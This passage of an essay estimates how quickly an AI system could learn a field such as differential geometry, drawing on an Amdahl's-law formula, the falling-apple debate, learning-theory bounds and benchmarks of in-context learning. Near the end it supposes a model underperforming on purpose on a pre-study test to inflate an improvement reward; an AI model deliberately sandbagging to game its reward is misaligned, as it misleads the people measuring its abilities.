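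Forecasts of the speed-up also vary widely. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, from June 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt estimated that a model in 2030 would process words five times as fast as people, with a range from half to twenty times. He thought developers could raise this to 125 times by paying five times as much per arithmetic operation. That is twenty-five times the speed for five times the cost, which fits the rule Epoch AI describes, so network latency could limit this speed-up too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of 10 to 100 times human speed, as quoted on slides for a talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A speed-up of 50, about the middle of his range, would require roughly 270 tokens a second if human speed is measured by silent reading.

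### The estimate

A simple formula combines these quantities. The wall-clock time T that a machine needs to learn a field is roughly

T = (H / (e × v)) × (q + (1 − q) / n) + L

where H is the number of hours a human would study, e is the machine's sample efficiency relative to a human, and v is its thinking speed-up. The share of the study that forms a serial chain is q, the number of copies is n, and L is any delay while the learner waits for the outside world. The part with q and n is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs on many processors.

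Suppose H is 1,000 hours and the machine learns as much from its material as a person does, so e is 1. Let v be 50, q be 0.5, n be 100 and L be zero. A single copy would need 1,000 divided by 50, or 20 hours. Half of that work is serial, so it takes ten hours however many copies there are. The hundred copies split the other ten hours of work and finish it in six minutes, for a total of 10.1 hours. Under these assumptions, the claim about differential geometry would be true.

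Changing the assumptions has very uneven effects:

| Change to the first case | Time needed |
|---|---|
| None | 10.1 hours |
| Study hours of 150, a single course | 1.5 hours |
| Study hours of 6,000 | 61 hours |
| One copy instead of 100 | 20 hours |
| A million copies | 10 hours |
| Serial share of 0.9 | 18 hours |
| Speed-up of 5 | 101 hours |
| Speed-up of 10,000 | 3 minutes |
| Sample efficiency of 0.01 | 1,010 hours, or six weeks |
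| Sample efficiency of 0.01 and speed-up of 10,000 | 5 hours |

With q at 0.5, an unlimited number of copies would at most halve the time. The effect of sample efficiency has no such limit, but sample efficiency is the hardest of these numbers to guess, because only experiments on learning can establish it. With the other values unchanged, the machine finishes within a day only if it is at least 42 per cent as sample-efficient as a person. A learner at one per cent would take much longer than a day unless it also had a speed-up like the one in the hardware argument.

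The formula probably underestimates how long an inefficient learner would need. It accounts for low sample efficiency only by adding study time, which assumes there is always more to study. At one per cent efficiency, the machine would need material and practice worth 100,000 human hours, and there may not be that much good material on a specialised branch of geometry. If there isn't, the machine would have to reread the same books or set itself new exercises, and neither is certain to help as much as fresh material.

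Two of the inputs also depend on each other. A model that reasons at length about each page may learn more from it, which raises e, but it also takes longer, which lowers v. Multiplying the best published speed by the best published sample efficiency could therefore give a learning speed that no machine can reach.

Setting L to zero is easier to defend for differential geometry. Some writers argue that knowledge comes from interacting with the world, so an AI would have to learn slowly. Sotala replies that a learner can also get feedback from fixed material, and lists mathematics among the subjects an AI could master largely without outside contact. Laboratory subjects would need a larger L.

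### What copies can share

Adding copies is often easier than adding speed. Once a chip has fetched a model's parameters from memory, it can use them in many forward passes at once, so serving many copies costs little more than serving one. But *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* points out that running 1,000 one-second passes side by side does not shorten any of them.

Some forecasts leave out the serial chain. Steinhardt estimated that copies of his 2030 model could do 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning in a day, because they have identical parameters and can share what they learn. That is about 900,000 days of study, or close to a million copies each learning for one day. Rose Hadshar takes a similar approach in *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* (2024). She treats parallel learning as the speed of one system multiplied by the number of systems, and says she is ignoring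 other technical details.

This sets q to zero in the formula. With a million copies and the other values from the first case, the machine would learn differential geometry in less than a tenth of a second, before any copy could generate a sentence about it. But a million copies that had each learned only the beginning of the subject would not together have a geometer's knowledge of it.

Notes and solved problems are the easiest things for copies to share. If one copy notes that a certain substitution simplifies a certain equation, the others can add the note to their input. Sotala cites a forecasting tournament in which people who shared information in teams did better than people with comparable training who worked alone. By the end of the first year, the teams were ahead by 0.05 to 0.10 points on an accuracy scale on which the very best forecasters were 0.12 points ahead of the rest. He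 thinks the teams would have gained more if their members had not all had to study much of the same background, and if they could have exchanged knowledge faster than by reading and writing. Copies of one model already have the same background, but they also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy is a less independent check than a second person.

Exercises are harder to divide among copies than research problems. In research, people want the answer, and it doesn't matter who finds it. But a student does a textbook exercise to build skill, and the answer is often already in the back of the book. If a hundred copies do one exercise each, every copy gets practice from only one and can read the other ninety-nine solutions. For every copy to gain the full skill, they have to combine the changes in their parameters.

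Combining the parameters of two copies can fail even when both have learned the same thing. Suppose a network multiplies its input first by a and then by b, and two copies learn separately to multiply by six. One ends up with a = 2 and b = 3, the other with a = −2 and b = −3. Both are correct, but averaging their parameters gives a = 0 and b = 0, so the merged network always returns zero. Large networks have an enormous number of these equivalent arrangements, and nothing makes two copies trained from different starting points settle on the same one.

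Copies that start from the same trained model and change only a little usually remain compatible, so developers can often average their parameters with good results. But if a hundred copies have each learned something different, a plain average keeps only a hundredth of each change. Adding up the full changes avoids this, but copies may have moved the same parameter in opposite directions, or their combined changes may move it too far. Newer merging methods shrink the changes or discard those that conflict, which reduces these problems but loses part of what the copies learned.

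In pretraining, developers avoid the problem by keeping the copies in sync. Each copy processes different text and proposes an adjustment to the parameters. After every step, the system averages these adjustments, and all the copies continue from the same parameters. This is reliable, but the steps must also run one after another. Beyond a certain number, additional copies mostly compute the same adjustment as the others.

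The estimate for geometry does not depend heavily on merging. If copies could divide only the worksheets, which take up 30 of the Aberystwyth module's 184 hours, q would be about 0.84 and learning would take about 17 hours. If merging failed and notes didn't help, a single copy with the same speed and sample efficiency would still finish in 20 hours.

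## How little material a learner can manage with

Sample efficiency has a large effect on the estimate for differential geometry. With the other values from the first case, a machine that learned a hundred times as much from its books as a person does would need six minutes. The upper limit on sample efficiency depends on how much an ideal learner could extract from a given amount of material. Eliezer Yudkowsky made what is probably the best-known claim about that.

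### Three frames of a falling apple

In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky writes that a Bayesian superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see a bent blade of grass. A Bayesian superintelligence gives every hypothesis a probability and adjusts it after each observation by the rules of probability theory.

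He claims only that general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newtonian mechanics. He does not say that the machine would believe the theory or could use it.

Most of the essay is a story about an Earth full of very clever people who receive a message from outside their universe, at about one bit a second, through flickering stars. The message is a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each, or about 4.2 million bits. The scientists have ten years to study it before the next grid arrives. Two theories survive: that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change by fixed rules. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224. The second grid favours the five-dimensional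 theory, the third shows accelerations, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

Yudkowsky supports the claim about the apple by saying that our own civilisation would also think of general relativity if it had ten years for each frame. The claim is therefore about how little material a learner needs, and it allows the learner a very long time to study that material. If a million people worked on each frame, three frames would take thirty million years of human work. A single machine that thinks 50 times as fast as a person would need 600,000 years to do the same work.

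Yudkowsky accepts that a learner can learn only so much from data. On average, one more bit cannot eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives shorter programs a higher starting probability, but it would need infinite computing power. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come close to using its sensory data efficiently.

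### What the frames contain

The most detailed reply is from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who in 2023 worked through what such frames could show. The first frame rules out a huge number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly before the second frame, points near its centre move further across the image than points near its edge, which suggests a solid three-dimensional object.

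Three frames are the minimum for detecting acceleration. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the distances the apple has fallen in each frame, and the frames are a time Δt apart, then

y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁ = g Δt²

where g is the acceleration. At 30 frames a second this comes to about 11 millimetres, which a webcam could detect. It takes a fourth frame to check that the acceleration is constant, and after a few more, extra frames add very little. As titotal puts it, a better camera is no help if the lens cap is on.

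Newton's law of gravity, which says that masses attract each other, is much harder to find because the attraction between small objects is so weak. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that distance, apparently because of an error in dividing by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. To explain the fall by attraction, the learner would have to imagine an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Simpler explanations would be that the ground pulls on things, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

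Telling general relativity from Newton's theory is harder still. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to an apple's fall are on the order of one part in a billion. Over three frames, the difference in position is less than a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom. A learner that did not already know g would get a very slightly different value for it. Near the end of the post, titotal reveals that the apple and the grass are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity.

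This is a convincing case that a learner could not conclude general relativity from the frames. But part of it supports the weaker claim that a learner might think of the theory. titotal argues that, for anyone who does not know about the Earth, two apples of different mass falling side by side are evidence against Newtonian gravity, and the accelerating spaceship is a rival explanation. Einstein started from the same two ideas, that bodies fall alike and that uniform gravity is equivalent to acceleration. A learner that already knew the geometry of curved spaces might take them as a hint.

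### Thinking of a theory and believing it

Defenders of the claim can say that having a hypothesis is much weaker than drawing a conclusion. titotal accepts that a machine might write down the equations while playing with mathematics, but adds that a monkey at a typewriter could too. A comment on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* offers a better defence. The commenter argues that people tend to keep one favourite theory, but a machine with enough memory could keep millions, weight them by probability and act on the whole collection. Some would be correct theories of gravity. The commenter admits that three frames are probably too few for the machine to act effectively.

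The strength of this defence depends on how many hypotheses there are. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky points out that a mind cannot pick one target out of a million with only 19 bits of evidence, even on a hunch, because a million is about 2²⁰. He infers that Einstein must already have had enough evidence to single out the equations of general relativity when he first thought of them.

The same reasoning applies to the webcam. A commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the forum version of titotal's post, says Yudkowsky estimated that the laws of physics take only about 500 bits to write down. If so, and if the learner starts by treating all 2⁵⁰⁰ possible statements of that length as equally likely, it needs about 480 bits of relevant evidence to narrow them to a million. Even one frame contains far more than 480 bits, but most of the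 frame's bits repeat their neighbours or describe the skin of the apple, and nobody in the discussion shows how to count the ones relevant to gravity.

Another commenter in the same discussion raises a problem that seems more serious. To predict pixels, a learner has to work out the laws of physics and also that there is a camera, a planet and an apple, which take many more bits to describe than the laws do. The commenter guesses that an ideal learner would mostly favour laws that were more complicated than Newton's but had a simpler connection to the image.

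Which theory counts as simple also depends on what the learner already knows. One participant in the discussion suggested that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind that thoroughly understood curved spaces. titotal first objected that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, but later agreed that general relativity could be called simpler for someone who knew all the physics that Einstein knew. A learner could not get that physics from three pictures of an apple.

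So Yudkowsky's sentence may be true as written, for a machine that has already worked out a lot of mathematics and can consider an enormous number of theories at once. But it gives little support to the idea that a machine could learn usable physics from a few seconds of video.

### Information that nobody can extract

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* goes further. Its pseudonymous author, who has a doctorate in computer science, doubts that any superintelligence could find the law of gravity in the three frames, even if they contain enough information to identify it.

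The argument separates two limits, one on information and one on computation. The first applies when a man tells you only that he has three siblings, of whom the first is male and the second female. You can't work out the sex of the third, however intelligent you are. The second applies to finding the shortest route through a list of cities. A map contains all the information you need, but trying every route soon becomes infeasible, since twenty cities already allow about 60 million billion round trips.

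Good algorithms have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of cities without trying every route, so the example is less discouraging than it looks. The essay's author also calls the comparison with gravity loose, and allows in a footnote that the computation needed to discover gravity might grow only in proportion to the amount of data, but suspects that each piece of data would still take a very large amount of work. The argument therefore gives good reason to think there is a minimum number of steps, but doesn't provide an estimate of it.

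One reader objected that there must also be a limit on how fast a computer can multiply, yet nobody would bet on all of humanity in a multiplication contest against a ZX81, a home computer from 1981. Yudkowsky makes the same point about data, noting that the power of a supernova is bounded too. In the estimate for geometry, the serial chain takes up half the study time. The essay supports including such a chain but does not help to decide its length.

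### How many examples are enough

Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how learners generalise from examples, has a standard result about information. Suppose a learner starts with a finite set of hypotheses, one of which fits perfectly, and sees random examples from the same source that will later test it. It can then choose any hypothesis that agrees with all the examples, provided it has seen at least

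m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

of them. Here |H| is the number of hypotheses in the set. It has nothing to do with the study hours that H stood for in the earlier formula. The learner will accept an error rate of ε on new examples, and δ is the chance it will accept of getting misleading examples and doing worse than that.

The proof starts with a hypothesis whose error rate is above ε. It agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H| e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

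Let ε and δ both be 0.01. With 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, or about 10³⁰, the learner needs roughly 7,400 examples. With 2¹⁰, or 1,024, it needs about 1,150. Prior knowledge that narrows the larger set to the smaller one saves about 6,250 examples, or 69 for every halving. This saving is small for ruling out nearly all of 10³⁰ possibilities because the number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

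The saving in computation can be far larger. A machine that tested a billion hypotheses a second would take about 40 trillion years to go through 2¹⁰⁰ of them and about a microsecond to go through 2¹⁰. The formula leaves out this computation because it assumes the learner can somehow find a hypothesis that fits.

Some sets of 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses are easy to search, though. Suppose mushrooms are edible if they have every feature on a secret list, drawn from 100 possible features. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists. The learner can start with all 100 features and, whenever it sees an edible mushroom, cross out the ones that mushroom lacks. Even 7,400 examples take fewer than 740,000 checks, which a computer finishes in well under a second. A 100-bit encryption key is also one of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, and a few messages with known contents are enough to identify it. But if the cipher is good, nobody knows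 a method much faster than trying the keys one by one.

The formula gives a number of examples that is always enough, but a learner may need far fewer. Random examples are wasteful because many show the learner something it could already predict. If the learner could ask yes-or-no questions that each halved the set of remaining hypotheses, it could pick out one hypothesis from 2¹⁰⁰ with 100 answers, the fewest that Yudkowsky's limit allows. A good teacher or a well-designed set of exercises provides some of this benefit through examples that expose likely mistakes.

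### Where prior knowledge comes from

Prior knowledge can be part of a learner's design. Convolutional networks, for example, examine an image through a small sliding window, so they can recognise a cat wherever it appears without having to learn about cats in each corner separately. Computer scientists call such a built-in tendency an inductive bias. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, which gives this example, treats the bias as knowledge that the learner starts with and that had to come from somewhere, such as a designer, earlier training or evolution.

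People seem to start with little inherited knowledge. A commenter on the essay notes that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, which would limit how much knowledge anyone could inherit. The author replied that turning a genome into a brain might add information, and would not be surprised either way about whether humans are close to the maximum possible data efficiency. Evolution never selected for knowledge of tensor calculus, so whatever allows people to learn it must be fairly general. This suggests that a compact starting point for fast learning is possible, but it does not show how to write one down, and evolution took a very long time to produce ours.

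Prior knowledge also has to be correct. If it rules out the true hypothesis, the learner cannot recover that hypothesis from more examples. Einstein's mistaken belief about weak static fields, for example, helped lead him to reject equations very close to the right ones, and a faster thinker with the same belief would have rejected them sooner.

### Learning mathematics from a book

A learner of physics has to find out which of many possible worlds it lives in, but mathematical theorems follow from definitions and axioms, so the work of learning them is almost entirely computation. Once someone has defined a metric and a connection on a sphere, for example, no observation can change its curvature. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* says that mathematics technically has no input data, but that there is probably still a hard limit to how fast any intelligence could infer certain mathematical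 facts.

Board games are similar, because the rules determine which moves are good. One reader of the essay recalled that AlphaZero, a program that learned games by playing against itself, could go from the rules of chess or Go to superhuman play in an afternoon. The author answered that several million games are a lot of processing. That is true, but if the reader is right about the afternoon, a lot of processing need not take a long time, at least where a program can generate its own practice and the rules settle who won.

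Proofs are harder to search for than moves, because a learner making valid deductions gets little indication of whether it is getting closer. Suppose a proof has 30 steps, with ten plausible choices at each. A learner trying every sequence would have up to 10³⁰ to go through. If a textbook gives every third line, the learner only has to fill ten gaps of three steps each, with at most a thousand sequences to try per gap, or 10,000 in total. Real mathematicians do not search blindly, and real gaps vary in difficulty, but the example shows why reading a proof takes so much less work than finding one.

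A reader also learns from a textbook which definitions are worth having. Logic alone doesn't single out the Riemann tensor from the countless expressions one could build from a metric and its derivatives. Geometers took more than seventy years to get from Gauss's work on surfaces in the 1820s to the article from which Einstein learned tensor calculus, and they worked out the general concept of a connection even later. A student covers all of this in one term, in an order that several generations of teachers have improved.

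Such a book contains little information. English carries roughly one bit per letter once its redundancy is removed, so 100,000 words come to perhaps 600,000 bits, plus somewhat more for the formulas. That is about a seventh of the raw size of a single grid in Yudkowsky's story. But nearly all of the book's information is about geometry, whereas hardly any of the information in a picture of an apple is about gravity.

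It is also clearly enough, because people learn the subject from one or two books and probably a few hundred exercises. They need far fewer than 7,400 examples because they already know calculus and linear algebra, and the book states the general rules, so they do not have to guess them from examples. The limits on information therefore allow a machine to learn geometry from a book at least as efficiently as a person, but they do not guarantee that any particular machine will. Only experiments can show how much present models learn from unfamiliar text.

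A textbook reader only has to check the arguments and practise until unfamiliar problems become manageable. Both take computation, but no known theorem shows that they require anywhere near a thousand hours of human thought. A machine that had to rediscover the field would also have to do the searching that geometers did, and the 1,000 hours in the estimate would be far too low a starting point for that.

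## How present AI systems take in unfamiliar material

Present language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to find unfamiliar material to test them on. Tanzer and colleagues built a test around a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua in which hardly any texts exist. A model gets the grammar, a word list and some translated sentences in its input, and has to translate other sentences between Kalamang and English.

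A model that translates with the help of a book in its input is learning in context, so it has to read the whole book again in every new session. As it reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when it writes the translation. Reading is fast because the model can process many input tokens at once, while it has to write output tokens one by one.

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives results for translation into Kalamang. Translations are scored with chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a reference version. The first model scored 45.8, even though the grammar book was too long for its input. A linguist doing the same task scored 57.0. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that could take in the whole book, then scored 59.1.

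Gemini appeared to get slightly more out of the book than a trained person did. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) raises several objections to this comparison. The test sets contained only 50 short, easy sentences each, the linguist may have learned from some of them during the test, and chrF ignores word order. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) even describes the models as failing to match the human. A two-point gap on such a small test could easily be chance, so it is probably fairest to call the two about equal.

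### Explanations and examples

Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the book had helped. They separated the example sentences, which make up less than a fifth of the text, from the grammatical explanations, and gave different parts of the book to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model. They scored its translations on chrF++, a version of the measure that takes word order into account. When translating into Kalamang, the model scored 11.0 with no material, 22.6 with the explanations alone, 33.7 with just the example sentences and their word-by-word analyses, and 34.4 with the whole book. When it translated from Kalamang, adding the explanations to the examples lowered the score by 0.3.

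This makes it less likely that a model could learn geometry from a textbook, because the general rules in a textbook only help a reader who can apply them after reading them.

Shaw and colleagues found much the same for Kalamang with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model:

| Material in the input | chrF score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.4 |
| Grammar | 44.7 |
| Example sentences | 56.7 |
| Both | 58.2 |

The last two results are well within one standard deviation of each other.

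Kanuri is an African language with almost ten million speakers but few digital texts. In one test, a linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 sentences using a 373-page grammar and a dictionary. The work was slow because the linguist had to break each sentence into grammatical units, look up the words, and then consult the relevant sections of the grammar. The linguist scored 19.3 on chrF. GPT-4.1 scored 19.2 with the dictionary and 2,001 example sentences, and 17.7 when it had the full grammar instead. On a scale for accuracy of meaning, where 100 meant a judge could not tell the translations from a native speaker's, the linguist scored 27 and GPT-4.1 with the example sentences scored 29.

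The person and the model did about equally badly, and neither had learned Kanuri well enough to use it without the books.

Petty and colleagues argue that models can use explanations. They generated pairs of artificial languages and gave models only the rules, with no example translations. For English and Japanese, one such rule would state that the verb comes before its object in English and after it in Japanese. Others would pair up the words, so "I open the box" becomes "watashi wa hako wo akemasu". The artificial languages use invented words, so no model can have seen them before. Each sentence also has a known correct translation, so the researchers can score answers exactly.

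GPT-5's translations were almost always right with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules and words a human language would need, and noticeably for sentences of more than 20 words. Models had no trouble rearranging words into an unfamiliar order. Their most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the list, making up a word, or leaving one untranslated, so they seem to have had more trouble keeping track of a long list than understanding the rules. They also did better with more common alphabets, performing best in Latin script and terribly in Hebrew script with vowel marks, even though the alphabet has nothing to do with the grammar.

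The two findings may be compatible. The Kalamang grammar describes the language for linguists rather than teaching it, while the artificial grammars are short, explicit and free of exceptions. A geometry textbook lies somewhere in between. It is written for learners and has far fewer terms than a language has words, but using it takes much longer chains of reasoning than translating a sentence.

### Other new subjects in the input

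Translation is very different from mathematics. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of subjects, with 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of documents. To prevent models from answering from memory, experts made up the content, altered existing facts and definitions, or chose very obscure material. For example, a model may have to decide cases under the laws of a fictional country. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks.

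When given the documents, the ten models solved an average of 17.2 per cent of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. All the models scored above 29 per cent on legal and regulatory rules. On new mathematical formalisms, the category closest to learning geometry, most scored below 15 per cent.

These figures make the models look worse than they are, because each task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria and a solution counts only if it meets all of them. If a model had a 92 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would solve about 24 per cent of tasks with that many criteria. In practice failures tend to cluster, so the true rate per criterion is probably lower. One task involved planning a delivery of hazardous goods using the manual for a fictional drone system. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use a command that was not in the manual,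 but failed because it left out the mandatory airspace request.

Scores also depend on which model grades the answers. Dou and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the judge and found that it agreed with two other models more than 90 per cent of the time. In *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), GPT-5.4 passed only 3.7 per cent of the tasks with itself as the judge. The paper attributes this mainly to formatting errors and possibly to strict judging, so the low score is not evidence that the newer model learns less.

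Some of the failures seem to be failures of learning. According to Dou and colleagues, more than half of GPT-5.1's unsuccessful solutions ignored something in the documents, and more than 60 per cent misapplied something (one solution can do both). *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 per cent of the requirements it examined to the task or its documents, mostly to explicit statements. The models had the information but did not use it properly. Twelve existing methods tested in the paper brought only limited gains over putting all the documents in the input.

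Extra reasoning helped only a little. It raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, while GPT-5.2's scores stayed the same or fell in several categories. In terms of the earlier estimate, extra reasoning made these models slightly more sample-efficient but slower.

Length is a more serious problem for a book. All the models did worse with longer inputs, and the success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 fell by more than 20 percentage points between the shortest inputs and those above 120,000 tokens. A textbook of 100,000 words comes to about 133,000 tokens. Long inputs also take up a lot of memory and reduce output. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model with 70 billion parameters needs 84 gigabytes to store its intermediate results for 128,000 tokens. For a smaller model on a single chip, going from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens of input cut the total output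 for all users by a factor of 77.

Models find untidy material harder still. In *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses group chats, personal archives and similar records, the best of ten models solved 19.3 per cent of the tasks and the average was 13.8 per cent. A geometry student doesn't have to learn from such records, so the original benchmark is the better guide here.

### Making the learning last

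A model needs some lasting change to keep what it has read. The obvious method is to continue pretraining on the new book. In a variant of this, Eyuboglu and colleagues left the model's parameters unchanged and trained a small add-on, which they call a cartridge, to replace the intermediate results that the model would store while reading the text.

A cartridge is a small trained memory that a model loads in place of a text. A cartridge trained to predict the text itself memorised it perfectly and used 107 times less memory than keeping the full text in the model's context. But the model became worse at answering other kinds of questions about the material.

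Their solution was to have the model study the text by reading a section and generating a conversation in which it quizzes itself about the contents. Some of the prompts are about the structure of the whole text, so that the conversations cover more than isolated details. The researchers then train the cartridge on these conversations, adjusting it so that, at each token, the probabilities the model assigns with the cartridge move closer to those it assigns with the text in its input.

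Cartridges trained in this way matched ordinary in-context learning on several long-text tests while using 38.6 times less memory and producing output 26.4 times as fast. They also helped with a Kalamang textbook of 484,000 tokens, which was too long to fit in the model's input. With a cartridge trained on the textbook, a model with eight billion parameters scored 11 chrF points higher than it did with only the first 130,000 tokens in its input, and about the same as it did with a selection of the most useful parts.

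This kind of study takes extra computation, which is worthwhile mainly if people will ask many questions about the same text. The training target is the same model with the text in front of it, so the cartridge will also learn any errors the model makes in interpreting the text. A cartridge only works while it is loaded. *SIEVE* (2026) instead aims to store such material in the model's parameters, and for Kalamang it uses units such as single grammar rules and groups of word translations.

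Cartridges might help copies share knowledge. Averaging the parameters of two trained copies can destroy what both have learned, but Eyuboglu and colleagues could put separately trained cartridges side by side, without retraining, and ask questions about several documents at once. A hundred copies could each study a different book this way. Splitting one geometry textbook among them would work less well, because a copy given only the later chapters would not understand them.

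Changing a model's parameters can also work with little text. Aycock and colleagues trained a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters on the roughly 1,200 sentence pairs in the Kalamang grammar. It came within 0.2 points of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had the entire book in its input. The translation model had already been trained on about 200 other languages, so it started with much relevant knowledge, as a student of differential geometry starts with calculus.

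The main danger of changing the parameters is forgetting. For example, a tiny network might have two parameters, both equal to 2, and an old task of adding them to get 4. Its new task uses only the first parameter and requires the answer 5. Training on the new task changes the first parameter to 5, so the old task now gives 7. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since 5 and −1 would solve them, and it would find those values if it were trained on both tasks together. Developers can do the same with a large model by mixing old material into the new, but this adds to the cost of training, and they can't include everything the model has learned.

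An AI system that learns continually should improve with experience. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on long tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 42.2 per cent in its first trial and 47.7 in its second. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 27.0 to 40.2 per cent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 11.3 to 10.0 in one of its set-ups. Claude Opus 5's first trial took 32.8 hours and cost $411, and its second took 58.9 hours and cost $721. The other agents also used more time and tokens in their second trials, so the better scores may partly reflect more work rather than better learning.

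### Practice on problems with known answers

Students learn mathematics largely by solving problems, and models can do this too. Abram Demski describes the method in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with fellow researcher Tsvi about the prospects of language models. Developers give a model problems whose answers a computer can check. The model reasons at length and makes many attempts, and the developers then train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. This form of reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so the improvement lasts.

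Training requires a set of problems and a way to check answers. A geometry textbook with solutions at the back supplies some of both, at least for calculations such as the curvature of a given metric. A proof is harder to check because it can end at the right theorem and still contain a mistake. Demski complains that the models he has used write such proofs, often by assuming what they were meant to prove, and that the errors in newer versions are just harder to spot.

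The method also needs the model to succeed some of the time, because it trains on successful reasoning. Suppose the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and uses 20,000 tokens for each attempt. At 55 tokens a second, one attempt takes about six minutes, so a single copy would need about ten hours to produce one success. A hundred copies working in parallel would need about six minutes. Unlike reading, this part of learning divides well among copies. The updates still have to happen one after another, because each new round of attempts should come from the improved model.

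Each attempt also teaches the model very little. Marking an answer right or wrong gives at most one bit of information, and if the model fails 99 times out of 100, it gives less than a tenth of a bit on average. A teacher who pointed to the faulty line would provide far more. A person who gets a wrong answer can often find the faulty line without help, which is probably one reason why students need a few hundred exercises rather than a few million.

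### How much data people and models need

By Pinker's figures, GPT-3 needed more than 3,000 times as much language as a three-year-old child would have heard, even listening day and night. In the debate, Demski accepts that language models need far more data than people do, but he doesn't think the gap is fundamental.

Demski changed his mind about this when he read about the BabyLM challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as people learn from. By changing the models' design somewhat and going over the same text more often, they roughly matched GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Demski adds that larger models generally learn more from the same data. If he is right, developers can make up for scarce text with more computation, and a model with one geometry book might benefit from reading it many times. But by Demski's own comparison, GPT-2 wrote at roughly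 the level of a middle-school pupil, and nobody has shown that the same approach works for graduate mathematics.

A common objection to such comparisons is that a child doesn't start from zero. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and this arguably belongs in the human total. The usual reply is that the genome is small, so evolution must have supplied a good way of learning and little content. Tsvi draws a pessimistic conclusion from this. He thinks evolution found many ideas for building minds through a very long and rich search, that people have few such ideas, and that models' need for so much data is a sign that something is missing. Demski replies that developers can fix one shortcoming after another because they can try again when an attempt fails.

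The dispute matters for predicting when machines will learn as efficiently as people, but it doesn't affect the estimate for geometry, which concerns how many hours the course takes, whether the learner's head start came from evolution or pretraining. GPT-3's ratio of 3,000 applies to training a model from scratch. The Kalamang and Kanuri results suggest that a trained model needs far less than 3,000 times as much material as a person to learn something new, at least on simple tasks.

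### Training a model to study

Demski also found that models could explain textbook material without mistakes in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but made basic errors when he asked them to apply it in a somewhat new way. He compares them to students who have memorised the textbook but never done the exercises. He had not tried this with models trained for long reasoning, and newer models may well do better.

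This suggests training models on the activity of studying. Dou and colleagues propose a simple version, in which the training data contain knowledge that is new to the model, so that it has to learn from the documents it gets. Developers could extend this to whole textbooks. The model would read the first chapter, work through the exercises, check its answers, write notes and go on to the second chapter. At the end, it would take a test on unfamiliar problems. Its reward would be

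R = S_after − S_before

where the two scores are its results on equally difficult tests after and before studying. If the reward were only the final score, a model could earn it by knowing the subject already. With R, it earns a reward only for progress.

After many books, the model should be better at studying in general. It might learn to go back when an exercise goes wrong, or to test a definition on a simple case such as the sphere. It could keep what it learned about each subject only in its notes and then discard them, since the aim is to learn the next subject faster.

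One practical difficulty is that most textbooks are already in the training data, so developers would need new or invented subjects. Experts spent about 20 hours preparing each set of documents and its tasks for CL-bench, or 10,000 hours for all 500, and a full textbook would take much longer. Models could write the books, but someone would have to check that the invented mathematics was consistent. The model could also increase its reward by deliberately doing badly on the first test, so it would be safer to give that test to an earlier version of the model.

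The model would also get its reward only after days of study, as a single number that doesn't show which notes or exercises mattered. Testing after every chapter would help, but the model might then learn to cram for the next test and neglect what it needs five chapters later.

### A value for sample efficiency

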